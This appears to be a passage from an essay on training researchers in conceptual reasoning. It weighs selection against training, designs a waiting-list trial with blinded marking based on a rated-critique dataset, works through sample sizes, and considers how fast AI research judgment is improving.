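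The result depends on people just below the bar gaining as much as everyone else. If they gained only 0.1, the share would rise to 2.9 percent. The gain also has to be in the skill itself, since learning to answer test questions would lift people's scores over the bar without improving their research.

Selection and training work better together than this contrast suggests. Suppose a programme's trainees average one standard deviation above the population and vary as much as other people do. Then 16 percent of them are above the bar to begin with. These are the extra people who would clear it for every 100 trained:

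| Who gets the training | Everyone gains 0.3 | Everyone gains 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People in general | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Trainees one standard deviation above average | 8.3 | 2.5 |

Strong applicants can be worth training even if they improve less than other people, because more of them start close to the standard for a good researcher. If they gained only a third as much as people in general, training them would still add slightly more good researchers per place.

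### A trial with a waiting list

A training programme could find out whether its own course works:

1. Applicants who pass the normal selection write critiques of four short arguments, with no hint about where the flaws are.
2. The programme pairs people with similar scores and tosses a coin for each pair. One person starts the course now, and the other joins a waiting list.
3. The first group takes the course, for example twelve weeks of analysing arguments with individual comments.
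4. Both groups critique four new arguments at the end of the course and another four six months later, working alone and without AI.
5. People on the waiting list take the course after the last test.

People are more willing to accept random assignment when everyone on the waiting list eventually gets a place. The organisers should make the test six months later the main one, and say so before the programme starts. They should also compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who stopped attending, because those who finish are likely to be the keenest.

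The tests should use arguments that don't appear in the course, including some on subjects it never covers. The order of the argument sets should vary between people, so that a hard set doesn't distort the measured gains. One argument in each set should have no serious flaw, because a course in criticism could teach people to object to everything. After training in the law of large numbers, some people objected to large samples too.

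The programme could borrow its marking rubric from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including centrality (whether it attacks something the argument depends on), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity, and "dead weight" (material that isn't criticism of the argument).

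One text in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because that premise only reports what she believes. The second premise does make a moral claim, because calling all her beliefs true includes calling her moral beliefs true. A critique making this point received 0.95, 1 and 1.

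A critique can also be correct and still miss the main point. A supporter of approval voting, which lets people vote for every candidate they approve of, claimed that it frees voters from thinking tactically, and one critique shows that it doesn't. Four raters found the critique correct or almost entirely correct but gave it overall scores of only 0.27 to 0.35, partly because the case for approval voting also rests on other arguments.

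Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the dataset now has 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. Its makers estimate, from the agreement between experts, that the best possible judge's ratings would correlate with theirs at about .85. Because the dataset isn't public, it is a good source of arguments that trainees haven't seen. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of it. A trial should have two markers for each critique, at least one of them from outside the programme, so that people can't do well just by learning what their teachers like.

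Markers shouldn't know who wrote a critique, which group the writer was in, or whether it was written before or after the course. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of critiques from their raters, but the raters could still often tell which ones an AI had written. Markers might similarly recognise trained people by terms like "co-premises", so everyone should have to use ordinary words.

### How many people the trial needs

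With n people in each group, the standard error of the effect size is about √(2/n). A result is statistically significant at the usual level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of such a result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect size d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² = 15.7 / d²

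Detecting an effect of 0.3 therefore takes about 175 people per group (15.7 / 0.09), and detecting an effect of 0.7 takes about 32 (15.7 / 0.49).

The first set of critiques lowers these numbers, because adjusting for it removes differences between people that existed before the course. If scores on the first and last tests correlate at r, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many people:

| True effect | No pretest | Pretest, r = .5 | Pretest, r = .7 |
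|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 per group | 294 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 131 | 89 |
| 0.7 | 32 | 24 | 16 |

An effect size of 0.7 is optimistic for strong reasoners on a delayed test, so 0.2 or 0.3 is safer for planning. If a fifth of participants might miss the last test, the programme should divide the required sample sizes by 0.8, which raises 89 to about 111.

Using four critiques per test matters as much as the pretest, because the table lists effects on test scores, and random error in the scores makes those effects smaller than the true ones. If a single critique has a reliability of .40, which is only a guess, a true effect of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 × √.40 = 0.19, and the trial would need about 436 people per group without a pretest. Averaging four critiques would raise the reliability to about .73 and reduce the number needed to 240 per group.

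Even the trial with 89 people per group is too big for most single programmes. A programme with 30 places a year would need about six years to train all 178 people, so several programmes would have to run the trial together, each randomly assigning its own applicants. A trial with a single intake of 30, split into two groups of 15, could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or larger, even with a good pretest.

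The marking would also take a long time. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique. At ten minutes each, two markers would spend about 710 hours in total on twelve critiques from each of 178 people. A language model could do some of the marking. Cooper and colleagues found that a model rated new critiques fairly accurately once it had the rubric and three rated critiques of the same text. People would still need to mark a random sample from both groups, in case the model gave higher ratings to a style that the course teaches.

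Like the Princeton study, a trial with a waiting list doesn't compare the course with other training. The most useful comparison group would read and discuss alignment papers, since a programme has to choose between teaching reasoning and teaching the subject. Without a pretest, however, detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the two would take about 700 people per group.

### AI progress and the value of training

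The value of training people also depends on how soon AI can do the same work, because a doctorate takes years and AI's research judgment is improving within months. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts at designing and interpreting experiments on eight AI research problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem, and the top models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems themselves and chose ones with quick, clear feedback, so their result doesn't cover conceptual work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by the AI evaluation group METR in November 2026, does touch on conceptual work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows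 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which is based mainly on judging critiques like those in the proposed trial, had risen steadily since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling for judging critiques around August 2027. Someone who starts a doctorate now could therefore finish after AI has matched experts at judging critiques, but none of these tests covers choosing a conceptual question. This favours courses that take weeks rather than years, with more practice in choosing questions and in checking arguments written by AI.
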